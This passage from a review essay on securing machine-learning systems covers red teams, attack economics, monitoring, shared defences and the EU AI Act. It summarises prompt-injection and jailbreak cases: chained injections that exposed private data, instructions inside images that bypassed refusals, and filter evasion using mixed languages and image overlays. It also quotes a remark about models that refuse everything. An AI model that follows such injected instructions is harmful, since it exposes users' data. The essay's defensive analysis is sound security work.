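In one operation the team chained several weaknesses. It used prompt injections in a language the model handled poorly to discover the names of internal functions, then used hidden instructions to make the system write a script that ran those functions, which gave the team access to private data. The team wrote the injections by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model usually refused to help with illegal activities when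 the team asked in writing, but often complied when the instructions appeared as text inside a picture.

These operations are good evidence that testing a whole system finds weaknesses that testing the model alone would miss. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how many of the weaknesses Microsoft fixed, or whether anyone had exploited them. Google's repair of Gmail's file sorter is better evidence that a change helped, because the same team measured attacks on the old and new versions. Far fewer attacks succeeded against the new version, though the attacker in that test had to work from copies of the model. These results come from Google's own tests, and the company has not reported how much less malware reaches inboxes.

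### Putting a price on attacks and defences

Apruzzese and colleagues also want researchers to estimate what an attack costs, including the attacker's working time. An attack makes money if

n × s × v > F + n × c

where n is the number of attempts, s the share that succeed, v the gain from each success, c the cost of each attempt and F the cost of developing the attack in the first place. Most of F is somebody's time.

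Suppose a criminal spends three weeks, worth $6,000, finding a way past a fraud filter. Each attempt then costs $1, and each success brings in $50. If 10% of attempts succeed, the criminal makes an average of $4 per attempt and breaks even after 1,500 attempts. A defence that cuts the success rate to 4% raises the break-even point to 6,000 attempts. At 2%, the attack never pays, even though one attempt in 50 still gets through. A company could also leave the success rate at 10% and block the method within 1,000 attempts, in which case the criminal would lose at least $2,000 on average.

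An academic test would probably have counted the 2% defence as broken. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence is worth having even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. That seems right for spam and fraud, where criminals are trying to make a profit. But it is wrong for a target such as a border checkpoint, where an attacker may be willing to spend almost any amount of money or effort to succeed once.

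Companies and researchers seem to have done less about this recommendation than about any other. ATLAS now grades each technique by the evidence behind it, so an analyst can tell which attacks have worked only in research. The grades help analysts judge how likely an attack is, but not how much it would cost. Vendors of language models publish attack success rates, which give a rough value for s in the vendors' own tests. Estimates of F are still mostly guesswork, and F falls as AI agents do more of the attacker's work.

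### Giving the problem an owner

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink and colleagues recommend that companies prepare by changing how they organise the work. They don't prescribe particular defences, partly because today's may not last. Each machine-learning team would have a "champion", someone keen on security whom the company supports and rewards for promoting it. Companies that could afford to would also hire a specialist in attacks on models. Others could make do with a member of the security team who understands machine learning and could at least get sensitive data removed from training sets.

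The evidence for champions comes from ordinary software, where studies found that they got developers to talk to security staff and adopt fixes. Another survey found that apps received security updates more often when a security expert was involved, though fewer than a quarter of the developers surveyed had access to one. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for machine-learning teams. Champions would probably help there too, because the obstacles are similar, but they would have more to teach. Many software developers in the earlier research already knew about common flaws, whereas most of the machine-learning practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed had misunderstood at least one important idea about attacks on models.

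Mink and colleagues also support extending the Security Development Lifecycle to machine learning, as Siva Kumar and colleagues had proposed. Scheduled checks give staff time for security work, which some say their projects don't otherwise allow, and get them to discuss attacks in ordinary meetings. Appointing a security expert can backfire if other staff conclude that security is now the expert's job, so Mink and colleagues want companies to assign individual security tasks explicitly.

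They would also teach attacks and defences in required undergraduate courses. The evidence that courses change what companies do is weak. The survey of 139 practitioners found only a slight link between taking a course and having more security measures, and the course may not have been the cause.

### Attacking a product before someone else does

Finding a weakness does little good if nobody has to fix it. WIRED's *Facebook’s ‘Red Team’ Hacks Its Own AI Programs* (2020) describes a 2018 contest in which staff from across Facebook spent three days trying to fool the company's AI. Cristian Canton, who organised the contest, said it convinced him to do this work full time. One team confused the hate-speech filters by mixing languages within a post. Another found a way to get pornography past Instagram's filters, but the company did not consider fixing this an immediate priority.

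Early the next year, Instagram users found it too. They laid grids or dots over pictures that broke the rules, which got the pictures past the filters and made more work for Facebook's human reviewers. According to WIRED, engineers trained the system to recognise the altered pictures only after this happened.

This is one of very few documented cases in which a company knew of a particular evasion attack, put off the defence and then suffered the attack. It is less clear whether the delay was a mistake, because Facebook had many weaknesses to fix, human reviewers could catch some of what the filters missed, and WIRED gives no figure for the cost. But the exercise had worked, since it predicted a real attack months ahead.

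Red teams have since become normal at the largest companies. *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI* (Forbes, 2023) draws on interviews with the heads of such teams at Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Meta. Between 2021 and October 2024, Microsoft's team tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. That was too much to do entirely by hand, so the team built a free tool, PyRIT, to automate part of the work.

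Lemos's *Companies Must Assess Threats to AI & ML Systems in 2022* reports that Microsoft also urged other organisations in 2021 to think of ways to attack their own AI, and later released a paper on assessing the risks, along with tools to automate the work. Two years later, none of the 21 practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed had heard of any such tool. People tend to adopt security tools when a colleague they trust recommends them, and few of these practitioners had a colleague who knew the subject.

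Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, question how much red-teaming achieves. They reviewed recent exercises in industry and the research on them, and found no settled meaning for the term. A vendor could use it for months of expert work or for an afternoon of typing offensive questions, and a customer could not tell which. Feffer and Sinha argue that companies may do useful work in private, but that offering red-teaming as a solution to every risk comes close to "security theater".

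Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge the scepticism. Their figures measure activity by counting operations and products. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to deal with them, so a full account would also need the product teams' records. Fixes can also make a model less useful. Canton told Forbes that a model that says no to everything is "super safe but it's useless".

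OpenAI offers stronger evidence that red-teaming helps, because it trains its models on the attacks its automated red team finds. Even in an outside company's test, prompt injections succeeded about a third as often against the new model as against the previous one, though the new model may have improved for other reasons too. Red-teaming seems to help most when developers use the findings directly to fix the system.

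### Watching for attacks and telling others

None of the 21 practitioners monitored a model for attacks, so Mink and colleagues recommend that companies start with light monitoring from outside the model. This need not reduce accuracy, and it would give managers some evidence for deciding on stronger defences. But a log of everything customers ask a model may contain a lot of private information.

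Better monitoring will also make a company's record look worse. The number of successful attacks a company records is

A × r × m

where A is the number of attempts, r the share that succeed and m the share of successes that the company notices. With 1,000 attempts, a 10% success rate and one success in four noticed, it records 25 attacks. If a new defence halves the success rate and better logs catch three successes in four, it records about 38, although the true number has fallen from 100 to 50. A manager who judged the defence by the incident count would scrap it. To find out whether a defence works, a company has to estimate the success rate separately, for instance by running the same attacks against the system before and after the change.

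Companies dislike admitting that someone has fooled their products, so MITRE offered to collect reports in confidence as a neutral party, as it had done for aviation safety. By 2023 it was accepting anonymised reports and working on a public database of flaws in AI models. The results have been modest, and most of the case studies in ATLAS are still exercises. Either few companies notice attacks or few are willing to report them, even anonymously.

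The reports that do circulate get distorted. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) usefully matches the techniques and countermeasures in ATLAS to the stages of building and running a model, so a data engineer can see which ones matter at each one. But it says attackers took more than $1 billion worth of data from Ray servers, when the figure in ATLAS is an estimate of what the hijacked machines were worth. MITRE's $77 million figure for the Shanghai tax fraud has a similar problem. Either number would mislead a company that used it to justify a budget, so a sharing scheme needs someone to check what its figures measure.

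Apruzzese and colleagues would like researchers and companies to share more than incidents. They suggest that companies publish outlines of how their systems work, as Facebook did with its spam defences, make joint research easier to arrange, and pay outsiders who report flaws. They also ask researchers to learn from mistakes rather than blame people for them, and to publish their code. Only half of the papers they reviewed had done so. Published code allowed Carlini to find the faulty line in the test of the SABRE defence, though such code often fails to reproduce a paper's results.

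Many security analysts will never open a separate catalogue for AI, but they may now learn about AI-related attacks anyway because MITRE has begun adding them to ATT&CK, the catalogue they already use. 三村 (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, reports that the version released on 13 October 2026 includes prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents.

### Building defences into shared software

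Practitioners told Mink and colleagues that they would look for a defence in the libraries and cloud services they already used. One thought that if TensorFlow's makers even mentioned these attacks, the news would spread widely. Mink and colleagues therefore ask the makers of popular libraries and platforms to include defences that are easy to use, cost little and barely affect the model's performance.

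Research on ordinary programming supports the idea. In one experiment, Android developers who could consult only Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, wrote much less secure code than those who had the official documentation or books. Another study found that cryptographic libraries with poor documentation and few examples led to less secure programs. Programmers evidently use the documentation and examples they have at hand, so a defence included in the standard example will reach people who would never search for one.

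Outlook Express protected its users by blocking remote images, and they did not have to know why. More recently, vendors have trained language models to resist prompt injection, which protects every customer who uses those models to the extent that the training works. Outside tests have measured some improvement, and no other change has such good evidence of an effect.

Only some defences make sense as library defaults. A library could reasonably limit queries or check signatures on training data by default, since neither alters the model. Making adversarial training the default would reduce accuracy for most users, many of whom don't face the threat. Much of the free software that companies have released so far, including PyRIT and MITRE's add-ons for its attack simulator Caldera, tests for weaknesses but leaves users to fix them.

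### Legal duties

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act now covers these attacks. It requires systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that recognise people remotely by their faces, to resist outsiders who try to change how they behave. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples (European Commission, *Article 15*).

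The words "where appropriate" give companies a lot of discretion. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, so a developer that keeps its training data in-house could argue that it needs little protection against poisoning. This flexibility is sensible, given the evidence that companies face very different risks, but it also means that the article will have little force until someone defines "appropriate", mainly through technical standards.

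In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems, citing the delay in preparing those standards as one of the reasons. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Under the previous timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027.

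Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, but systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding old products. It could also encourage suppliers to release products early and then avoid improving them much.

Article 15 will not cover some of the systems that criminals attack most. The Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out software that only confirms a person's identity, like the selfie checks that fraudsters beat in Shanghai and California, and software that detects financial fraud. Makers of high-risk systems will have to state how accurate their systems are, but Article 15 does not require them to publish accuracy under attack, so buyers could still be comparing products by a figure that doesn't measure robustness. The article does require the Commission to encourage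 ways of measuring robustness, which might eventually fill this gap.

Two other European rules apply earlier than Article 15. One is the Act's requirement, which has applied since February 2025, that companies that supply or use AI make sure their staff understand it well enough. This comes close to the training that Mink and colleagues recommend. The 2026 regulation weakened the rule because the original had burdened smaller companies, and it instead requires companies to take measures to help staff learn about AI. Neither version mentions attacks, so a course on writing good prompts might satisfy either one.

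The newer rule is narrower but much stricter. From 2 December 2026, nobody may put an AI system on the EU market if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, these safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. To be adequate, they must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such output. If people report a way around them, the provider must take reasonable steps to correct it.

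Compliance therefore depends on the effect of a company's safeguards, not just on having a policy or a red team. Testing the safeguards raises a legal problem, because a tester who gets past them may create illegal material. The preamble says the ban should not prevent red-teaming for child sexual abuse material where national law provides a defence for it, so what a company may test will depend on the country it works in.
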